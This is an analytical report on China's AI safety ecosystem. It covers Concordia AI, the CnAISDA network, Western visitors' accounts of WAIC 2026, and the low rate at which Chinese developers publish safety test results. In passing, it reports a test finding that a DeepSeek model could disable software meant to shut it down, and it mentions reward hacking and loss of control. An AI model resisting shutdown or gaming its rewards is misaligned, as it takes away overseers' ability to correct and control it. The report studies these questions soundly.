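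Concordia has published criticism of Chinese developers, which is the best evidence that it doesn't simply promote China. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that three Chinese developers seemed to have taken little action on frontier safety. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model didn't discuss testing alignment against any safety benchmark. Zhipu AI's chief scientist had spoken of research on "superalignment", the control of systems far more capable than people, but the company had published none. Shanghai AI Lab claimed to have reduced its model's tendency to exploit flaws in its training rewards, but didn't explain how it measured the improvement. Zhou, Ng and Tse also reported a claim by the payments company Ant Group that almost 20% of its large-model staff worked on ethics, and added that nobody outside the company could verify it.

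Concordia's newsletter reported CAICT's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that the risk indices in its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tests models, had risen severalfold. Labenz noted that Chinese models rank below the leading American ones there, and that Concordia publishes the results in both Chinese and English without apparent difficulty. Evidently the authorities tolerate criticism of Chinese models on safety grounds, though they might not tolerate criticism on other subjects.

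Concordia AI tends to be more reserved about the state. Its *Special Edition* on WAIC 2025 called the implementation of an official action plan "unclear" and the details of a proposed international organisation "vague". In another newsletter, Concordia pointed out that a government white paper on arms control had discussed chemical weapons but not other ways AI could contribute to mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. In each case, Concordia noted what was missing but didn't say that an official had made a bad decision. This could be caution from an organisation that has to operate under Chinese law. It could equally be the normal style of a reference work, since an analyst in Washington might have written the same sentences. To tell the two apart, one would have to find a clear failure by a Chinese regulator and see whether Concordia reported it.

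China Media Project warned in 2025 that the Party's goals for AI put serious constraints on Chinese enterprises and scientists. The warning wasn't about Concordia, but as an enterprise in Beijing, Concordia can't be exempt. These constraints matter most to foreign readers when Concordia is their only source, as with a meeting that no other English-language writer attended. They matter less when Concordia links to a Chinese document that readers can translate themselves.

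Concordia also admits a bias in its reports. For its review of 2024, it chose to cover experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, citing limits on data and space, and acknowledged that others in China disagree, so that part of the review can't show how many experts are worried. Evidence about public opinion was also limited. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported a 2024 poll in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI's development might lead to loss of control. They cautioned that more than two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and that it wasn't clear what "loss of control" meant in the question.

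## What do think tanks learn from interviews and visits?

Concordia AI's staff meet Chinese scientists and standards officials as part of their normal work. Analysts abroad have to arrange interviews or fly to China, and what they learn depends on who agrees to talk to them. CnAISDA is the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a useful test of how much such conversations add, because researchers wrote about it and its future members from public documents before anyone published a study based on interviews.

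### What the public record revealed

In October 2024, about four months before CnAISDA's launch, Elmgren and Guest (2024), of the think tank IAPS, used open sources in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* to try to identify the Chinese institutions most like the British and American AI safety institutes. They first reviewed writing in English, chiefly Concordia AI's publications and Sheehan's studies of how China makes its AI rules. They then searched in Chinese, on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", and for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and diplomacy. Finally, they ran similar searches limited to government websites. An institution qualified if it had close links to the government and worked on technical safety research, standards or cooperation.

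The paper's five strongest candidates were CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, TC260, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and a policy institute at Tsinghua University. When CnAISDA appeared, its eight members included CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Tsinghua itself. IAPS later noted that the paper had described most of the eight, which is a good result for a search of public material. But the paper's overview of candidates had no entry for another member, CCID, a centre under the industry ministry that works on industrial development and has little connection to AI. CCID had done so little safety work that a search for such work was unlikely to find it.

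Elmgren and Guest also found several new bodies that seemed to be hoping for recognition as China's official institute. One was a "Chinese AI Safety Network" announced by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They doubted that it was a centre of activity in China, partly because its website was only in English. CnAISDA's website turned out to be only in English too. An English-only website is decent evidence that a body does little in China, but it doesn't show that the body lacks official backing.

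DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) collected what the public could find five days before CnAISDA's launch in Paris. The institute's website had many dead links and listed eight institutions and ten experts, without saying what the experts did. An official list of events around the Paris AI summit called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", but DigiChina couldn't establish who led it, whether it would have a secretariat, or whether it was part of the government. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, still said only that CnAISDA "seems to be" China's response to the foreign institutes.

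### What the interviews added

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published the first detailed study of CnAISDA, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad, and also to advise the government. It showed no sign of testing models itself, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI all tested them. CnAISDA also seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed over 100 people.

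The study mainly added an account of how CnAISDA came about. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based scientist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The Party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight the following month. Over the autumn, people in China seemed to be debating what form an institute should take and who should run it, and several groups appeared to be bidding for the role. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that already used CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name.

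Anyone could have found the panel and the slide. The rivalry is harder to check, because the passage about it cites no source and uses hedges such as "seemed" and "appeared". The rivalry would explain why CnAISDA is a coalition, since a coalition spared the government from choosing a winner. But Canada, France and India had also spread the job across existing institutions, so the Chinese organisers may instead have copied a model that was becoming common.

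The interviews revealed less about who backed CnAISDA. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who became its public champion, had written that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found such claims credible, although the people making them stood to gain from being believed. The researchers couldn't identify the department responsible, but suggested it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same authors, reports that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing by October 2025. The NDRC now looks likely to be the department responsible, though the official may have been speaking for another part of the government.

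Singer and colleagues also reprinted part of CnAISDA's founding document in Chinese and English. In the English version, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in the Chinese version it calls only for early warnings about such systems. The English proposal is more specific, because setting a threshold means deciding in advance what level of danger is too high. Both versions mention existential risk, which is rare in documents from organizations supported by the Chinese government.

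### CnAISDA since its launch

The Carnegie study called the July 2025 WAIC an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. The results were modest. CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels and reissued the safety commitments that 17 companies had made the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. But DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was missing from the new version. In October, AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and had taken little substantive action.

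By July 2026, CnAISDA was at least busier as a host. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a workshop that CnAISDA organised during WAIC for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao opened it by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a scale for grading how well organisations manage AI safety.

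According to the notice, CnAISDA will "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier models, which sounds like more than a diplomatic role. But the work on show came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, which would presumably have done it without CnAISDA. Its member list hadn't changed since the launch, and the notice appeared on a Tsinghua institute's website. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* found in mid-2026 that Beijing still had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It listed CnAISDA last among the interested parties, after seven ministries and agencies and the army.

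Geopolitechs had predicted that a planned international organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In July 2026, 29 countries founded that organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. No major Western democracy joined, and its programme is mostly about training and infrastructure for developing countries, so China still needs CnAISDA to talk to the British and American institutes.

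Even CnAISDA's English name took time to settle. The current version puts safety before development, but the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an English notice from one of the launch's organisers, put development first. If putting safety first was a deliberate message to foreigners, at least one organiser was not yet using it.

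### What visitors heard in Shanghai

Several Western analysts went to the 2026 WAIC and wrote about it soon afterwards. Their accounts are most useful for understanding how people in China think about the rules and papers that outsiders can already read.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects four essays for the Asia Society, an American organisation. Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and Ran Guo travelled to Shanghai. The fourth contributor, Kristy Loke, did not, and wrote about Xi's speech and China's policy of openness. The editor doesn't say in the introduction who paid for the travel.

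Graylin spoke to people at AI companies and to "contacts close to China's regulatory apparatus", but he names none of them. He reports that leading developers generally treat safety as complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. His contacts near the regulators said that in practice "safety" means security and control of information. He did find support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea several people raised without prompting.

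Triolo came away from the same conference much more impressed. He had attended technical workshops and closed-door meetings, spoken on a panel, and heard Zhou Bowen describe Shanghai AI Lab's plans for testing models and agents throughout their development. He concluded that China's safety institutions were maturing into a network with specialised roles, and that "Where is China's AI safety institute?" was the wrong question for foreigners to keep asking. But he saw little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could demand access to a company's model before release.

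The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin's gloomier findings are about companies and regulators, while Triolo's more hopeful ones are mostly about institutions that specialise in safety. Graylin also noticed that loss of control was gaining attention in some of those institutions. A visitor who attended only one set of meetings could easily have thought the views there were typical of the whole country. Guo, who spent ten days at events in Beijing and Shanghai, came away with a different impression, that many of the people there approached AI governance through rules on data.

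Nathan Labenz of Cognitive Revolution spent two weeks in China that July. To protect the people he met from being misrepresented, he voluntarily applied the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. He paid for his own flights and hotels and accepted about half a dozen meals. His podcast episode carried advertising from Anthropic, an American competitor of the Chinese developers. If that biased him, it probably wasn't in China's favor, and he began by acknowledging that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. But he said he aimed to rebut the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, so listeners should expect him to select evidence against it.

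Most of the specialists Labenz met were professors. In Beijing he also attended the launch of a safety research hub at Tsinghua that no English-language outlet seems to have covered. He found many Chinese safety papers strikingly similar to Western ones, but one conversation suggested that their authors may think about AI safety quite differently. He asked a professor who had published extensively on the subject whether colleagues ever sat at lunch comparing their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did that. The professor's colleagues didn't read *AI 2027* either, a well-known American scenario of AI escaping control, which the professor considered "too political". Someone who read only the papers might assume that Chinese researchers had adopted the worldview behind the Western work along with its methods.

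Labenz also heard that AI companies deal with CAC weekly and sometimes daily. Such frequent contact wouldn't show up in published regulations, and it makes informal pressure on developers more plausible. But under his rule, listeners can't tell whether one company described this or several did. Triolo's essay has a similar problem. It quotes a "leading AI safety researcher" joking that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", but doesn't say whether the researcher was a Westerner, which would make the joke better evidence of agreement between China and the West.

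Some of Labenz's most useful material concerns why officials and researchers seemed relaxed about open-weight models. One reason was their belief that the state could withdraw a dangerous model inside China by pressing cloud providers to remove it and tracking down anyone who kept running it. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, similarly found that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. Labenz considers this confidence a blind spot because copies abroad would remain, and no other government could recall a model so thoroughly.

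### Who agrees to meet a foreigner

Foreign visitors mostly meet English-speaking academics and policy experts. Tsinghua is the obvious place to find them, because it has exchanged people with foreign universities for decades and about 80% of the students on one of its master's programmes come from abroad. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) records 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI between that Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Fu Ying leads the centre, which also co-hosted CnAISDA's workshop in 2026. An analyst may therefore meet the same circle of colleagues at the talks, the workshop and an interview.

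Meeting professors rather than officials limits what visitors learn about policy more than what they learn about research. Universities produce much of China's safety research, so visitors can meet many of the people who do it, but professors don't decide which chatbots to approve. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, recommends CAC and its subordinate bodies as the best counterparts for talks on mandatory testing, and the NDRC for broader discussions of AI policy. None of the speakers named in the notice of CnAISDA's workshop came from either. Graylin's "contacts close to" the regulators could be officials, former officials or lawyers, who would know very different things.

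Security officials are even harder to reach. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly. Foreign analysts can read that statement, but they can't ask him whether the risks include a model that escapes control or only foreign spies and online dissent. Company engineers are easier to meet at conferences, but they have to worry about their employers and have less reason than professors to talk at length with a foreign think tank.

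People may also speak differently to a foreign visitor. Several people Graylin met argued that American limits on chip exports make AI less safe, because developers short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They may be right, but a company that wants more chips has reason to tell an American this either way. One could test the claim by checking whether the Chinese developers with the most computing power evaluate their models more thoroughly.

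Company leaders also told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's best models. Graylin offered three explanations: the companies hadn't heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restrictions were narrower than the reports suggested. It is also possible that the company leaders knew and chose not to tell a visitor.

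Interviews are still useful, most of all when they produce a claim that a document or another person can later confirm. Fu Ying had strong reasons to exaggerate the government's support for CnAISDA, but her claim was later confirmed this way. Interviews are least useful for learning how worried people are in general, because those with little interest in AI risk rarely volunteer to discuss it with foreigners.

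### Concern, ambition or control?

Well-informed analysts still reach very different conclusions. Singer and colleagues saw growing concern about catastrophic risk among the experts who built CnAISDA and, more tentatively, among China's leaders. Besides their interviews, they cited the Politburo's April 2025 study session and a speech in which China's ambassador to Washington compared AI to Pandora's box. But they thought the government had backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and in their follow-up they warned against mistaking progress for a high level of concern.

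In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Johnson (2025) argued that AGI is a top priority of the Party's technology planning. He relied on official documents and company statements and cited no interviews. Some of his evidence is strong. Beijing's city government has supported an institute devoted to general AI since 2020, and in 2023 it called for "exploring new paths" towards general AI. Alibaba's chief executive has described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

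The weak point is the translation of 通用人工智能. The term can mean AGI, but Elmgren and Guest note that its most literal meaning is "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal. Johnson reads it as AGI throughout. That is surely right for the Beijing institute, which wants to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. It is doubtful for a competition in Inner Mongolia that attracted 120 enterprises and accompanied the opening of a centre for using general AI in industry. Johnson also called the Politburo session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal, although the readout never mentions it.

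Chinese developers told Graylin that AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work", and described it as one long-term aim among several. Their answers support Johnson's view that the companies are pursuing AGI, but not that it dominates their plans, and they are not evidence of what the Politburo thinks. Johnson and Singer's team could both be right, since a government can want a technology badly and also fear it.

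Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, is harder to reconcile with the Carnegie study. Remler concluded that China's AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" and is an instrument of political control. This threat assessment from the Center for a New American Security, funded by Coefficient Giving, draws on benchmark scores, developers' descriptions of their own models, reports of cyberattacks and studies of what the Chinese military buys. Remler also held a roundtable and interviewed experts from government, industry and civil society, though it is unclear from the acknowledgments whether any were in China. The report is inconsistent about the seven leading developers, listing Baidu in its summary but replacing it with ByteDance in the main text.

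Singer and colleagues agree with much of the factual basis for Remler's claim. They wrote that China's 2023 rules on generative AI dealt mainly with politically sensitive content, and that economic growth came first. The factual disagreement is over whether Chinese governance contains anything else. Remler supports his claim by quoting two items from the list of risks in TC260's 2025 framework, "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety", but the same framework also warned about catastrophic misuse. His description is therefore close to the truth for binding rules, but too sweeping for voluntary frameworks.

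The remaining disagreement is about which factors matter most. Remler gives most weight to the Party's power over everyone involved, including a 2017 law that obliges all organisations to assist the intelligence services. Remler therefore expects any safety institution to end up serving the Party. Singer and colleagues give more weight to the individuals behind CnAISDA, several of whom were warning about AI before they had an official institute to lead.

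The two sides could cite the same event. Labenz points out that for about six months in 2023 the government stopped Chinese companies from launching their chatbots while it wrote standards. To him, this shows that China will slow its own industry for what it considers safety. Remler could answer that the standards were largely about political content. A similar delay over a model's ability to help someone build a weapon would be much harder to explain as political control.

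## What do Chinese AI companies disclose about safety?

Results from tests for dangerous abilities would tell outsiders more about a company's practice than a pledge or an interview, but Chinese developers rarely publish them. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese companies, dating from 2021 to 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai).

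### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned harmful answers, ways around a model's safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, and only if it was for a specific version of a model. A company's general description of how it tests would not qualify.

Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had results at or before launch. Another 16 got them afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. SecurityLab doesn't explain the other six releases with results, which SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result for that model.

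The nine launch documents also contained little about frontier AI risk. Four covered behavioural safety, meaning how a model responds when people ask it for something harmful. Three included results from tests of abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those abilities. These were the only such results SemiAnalysis found in more than five years of model launches by leading Chinese developers.

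Some outlets soon reported the finding less accurately. SecurityLab claimed in its headline that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, although it warned in the article that companies may have run tests internally. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that only 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by" a safety report. The share with results at launch was 1.1%, and a result can be much less than a report. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a short summary of a Reuters story, kept both percentages and the caveat about private testing.

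### Half the companies, few of their models

Another figure from 2026 sounds far more encouraging. The podcast Cognitive Revolution reported that five out of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. The two figures are compatible because the podcast counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. SemiAnalysis's nine companies released about 95 models each. If five companies had each published results for six models, the total would be 30, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis found.

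Both measures can mislead. A company could join the five by publishing one evaluation of one model, and would still be counted if it published nothing more for years. A count of releases gives a flagship model and a tiny variant the same weight. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released an experimental version and six smaller models trained on R1's output. If a reviewer counted all eight, a thorough safety report on R1 would cover only one release in eight. That might be too harsh, since a model small enough to run on a laptop is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But results for a large model don't always apply to its variants, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and a version specialised in programming may be better at cyberattacks than the original.

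Early models also lower the percentage, because few developers anywhere published safety tests in 2021, when language models could do much less harm. If half of the 857 releases were too old or too minor to need a report, and all 31 results belonged to the other half, the share would rise to about 7%. It would reach 50% only if just 62 releases needed a report. That is about seven per company, which is possible. But some of the 31 results probably belong to minor models, so the share for important models is likely to be well above 3.6% and well below half.

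Early models can't be the main reason so many releases lack published safety results, because recent ones do hardly any better. Chinese developers only began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in late 2024. SecurityLab reports that 93% of these releases had no published safety results, compared with 95% of all releases. Small variants could still account for much of the missing results. Checking whether each company's most capable model in each half-year had results at launch would give a better measure.

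The search may also have missed some disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* cites a supplementary file to a *Nature* article and a policy page on DeepSeek's website for information on the company's training data. Neither is an obvious place to look for facts about a model. Safety results could be in similar places, or in a WeChat post.

### How much silence proves

SemiAnalysis found that companies publish little. How strongly this suggests that they also test little depends on how often companies that do test publish their results.

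How much an observer can learn from a company's silence about safety testing depends on how often companies that test publish their results. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% estimate that a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. A company that doesn't test has no results to publish, so it is always silent. If companies that test publish one time in ten, they are silent nine times in ten. The probability that a silent company tests is then 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If companies that test publish eight times in ten, the probability is 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 17%, and silence is good evidence that the company doesn't test.

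The starting estimate matters too. This table gives the probability that a silent company tests, for three starting estimates.

| How often companies that test publish | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 18% | 47% | 89% |
| 5 times in 10 | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 8 times in 10 | 5% | 17% | 64% |

Developers must submit evidence of tests for political content to register a chatbot open to the Chinese public, so it makes sense to start with a high estimate, near the right-hand column, that they have run those tests. No rule requires tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a much lower starting estimate is reasonable there. If a company publishes nothing about either kind of test, a reader can therefore be nearly sure that it tested for political content but doubt that it tested for help with biological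 weapons.

The 813 silent releases provide less evidence than 813 independent decisions would, because companies tend to have habits about publishing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company tests its models, and that if it does, it decides separately for each release whether to publish the results, with a one in ten chance of publishing. Ten silent releases in a row would then lower the probability that it tests to about 26%. But if a company tests everything and its lawyers forbid publication, its tenth silent release provides no evidence beyond what the first did.

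Silence is more revealing when a company has published safety results before, because it has shown that it can test and is willing to say so. That puts it nearer the bottom row of the table. If Zhipu released its next flagship model without any safety results, that would be more worrying than if a developer that has never published any did the same.

### The pledges and the frameworks that should have followed

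At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other AI companies from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 explaining how they assess severe risks, what level of risk they consider intolerable and what they would do if a model reached it. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, many signatories did publish frameworks, though the quality varied considerably.

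In October 2025, eight months after the deadline, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. It described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, made a pledge that closely mirrors the Seoul text, which has far fewer Chinese signatories. The pledge has since been useful in presenting China's efforts to foreigners. China Daily pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions it, though the mention is not evidence that any company has kept it. It is unclear why DeepSeek is missing from the version reissued in July 2025. The company may have objected to the slightly stronger wording on frontier risks, or it may not have sent anyone to the event.

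During WAIC in July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the best-known Chinese framework for managing frontier risk, together with an analysis of the risks posed by various Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers noted that the lab had used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI safety institute. This work shows that people in China have the skills to write such a framework and test models against it, but the framework doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything.

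In December 2025, the independent panel behind the AI Safety Index, a scorecard discussed below, found that DeepSeek had published no safety framework, according to NBC News' *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*. The company also disclosed no policy on whistleblowers, who might be the first to tell outsiders if it skipped a safety test.

### What companies disclosed in late 2026

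Chinese companies became noticeably more open in the second half of 2026. Thorbecke's column lists most of the main cases.

Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, for its Hy4 model. It included independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese developer had published before. This is the most informative of the new disclosures because readers can examine the methods and outsiders did some of the testing. It also makes silence from Tencent's competitors a little harder to excuse, since it shows that a large Chinese company can publish such a document.

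Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek hired outside assessors to test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. In late October a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model was better controlled than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Both reports may describe the same assessment, though AsiaOne calls the tests independent. Paying for an assessment shows that someone at the company wanted to know the risk or to be seen checking for it. A risk policy would go further and state in advance which results would delay a release.

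Zhipu carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Outsiders can partly verify a staged release, unlike a promise, because anybody can check when the weights become available to download. In August, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, in the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), described a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by the company. If Zhipu spends that much on understanding what happens inside its models, it should soon publish many papers on the subject.

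Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could hardly have done that on purpose without measuring those capabilities, so the decision is evidence that it tested the model, even if it never publishes a score. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed, but a company can also keep its best model closed to charge for it.

Companies sometimes describe safety work in technical papers instead of evaluation reports. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, in which an agent learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. SemiAnalysis's definition would exclude a description of this work unless it came with safety results for a particular model.

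The new disclosures will barely change SemiAnalysis's percentage, because the total still includes every release since 2021 that came without results. Ten more releases, all with results, would raise the figure from 3.6% to 4.7%. Someone who repeats the calculation in 2027 could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

ByteDance's new safety department became public through a leak. On 13 October The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, reported an internal email announcing that the company's Seed laboratory would create a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) and Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relayed the story in English the same day. Yicai Global added that no other frontier laboratory in China had such a department. Two days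 later ByteDance was publicly recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

Ten jobs are a real but small commitment for a company of ByteDance's size. The claim that Seed is the first laboratory to have such a department also suggests that safety staff at the others, if they have any, work inside teams with other responsibilities and may have less power to delay a release.

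This department is easily confused with another one, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) had described in August as a top-level unit under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. That unit grew out of a data team. Its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data, but a count of safety departments by name would include both.

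### How American companies compare

Nobody seems to have applied SemiAnalysis's method to American releases, so there is no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. American companies also release small variants and minor updates, and counting them all would make these companies' disclosure look worse than their reputation suggests.

The nearest thing to a common measure is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. The other four were two American companies, Meta and xAI, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

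The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), added Alibaba Cloud and put the same three companies well ahead. The lower tier again included companies from both countries. xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment, and DeepSeek came seventh of the eight companies overall. The index is therefore better evidence of a gap between three companies and the rest than of a gap between the United States and China.

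The difference between American and Chinese companies later became clearer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named five companies that had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, and all five were American or American-owned. Meta and xAI had joined the leaders. The institute also complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. Companies can also change a published framework without saying so, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it removed a provision without listing the change, according to Longterm Wiki.

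Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the institute behind the index has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that the index's panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. The panel is therefore probably severe towards every company. It is less clearly unfair to Chinese companies in particular, but some of the criteria favour American habits. A public whistleblowing policy, for example, is more natural for a company in California than for one in Hangzhou. Like SemiAnalysis's count, the index can't distinguish companies that test in private from those that don't test, because its grades are based largely on public information.

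Broader surveys show poor disclosure in many places. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 leading AI agents, only four of which (13%) had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. Like SemiAnalysis, the review looked for documents on particular products and found a low share. Developers have also become more secretive in general. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. The index covers many subjects besides safety, including training data, so the fall doesn't show that companies have cut back on publishing safety tests.

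### Why companies publish so little

The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies have little to publish because they don't do much testing. Graylin and colleagues describe developers who see safety mainly as compliance, which fits this explanation. The complaint that American chip restrictions reduce testing is self-serving, but making it means admitting that companies test less than they otherwise might. The lack of dedicated safety departments before October 2026 also supports this explanation, as do the weaker safeguards of Chinese models, which Cognitive Revolution acknowledged, although a company can find a weakness through testing and release the model anyway.

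There is some evidence that Chinese companies do safety work they don't publish. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a tour of laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. On the tour, a researcher who trained AI agents said that the team took some of its cues on safety from Western institutions like METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. This one remark doesn't show how much testing the team does, but it suggests that at least one laboratory thinks about safety in ways that don't come from Chinese regulations.

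Companies may also believe that setting safety standards and checking models against them is the government's job. They have more reason to think so in China than in most countries, because the state has its own testers. CAICT invites companies to register their models, tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A round in July 2025 covered 15 models from three companies. Concordia AI reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark in February 2026. A developer whose model has a certificate may see little point in writing its own report.

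But companies choose whether to register, so those that expect to do badly can stay away. Three companies is also well short of the nine that SemiAnalysis reviewed. Someone at another laboratory on the Lingua Sinica tour said people there didn't consider Chinese benchmarks reliable. That remark was about judging models in general, but engineers who think so probably don't regard a state certificate as a substitute for their own safety tests.

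The behavior of American companies makes this explanation more plausible. The July 2026 index links the fuller American frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so American companies too seem to publish more when a law is about to require it. No Chinese rule yet requires developers to publish a frontier risk framework, but Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. If the legislation requires public reports and companies quickly produce detailed ones, they were probably testing already.

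A third possibility is that the reports exist but only regulators see them. This is partly true, since companies must submit test evidence to CAC when they register, and they often deal with the regulator in private. The ethics committees that companies must now set up also review projects internally, according to Concordia AI, and these reviews need not be made public. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* describes agreement with the Party's definition of safety as a substantial part of the tests that CAC has set. Private filing can therefore explain why outsiders see few results on content, but it does not easily explain the lack of results on biological weapons, unless companies send regulators more than the rules require.

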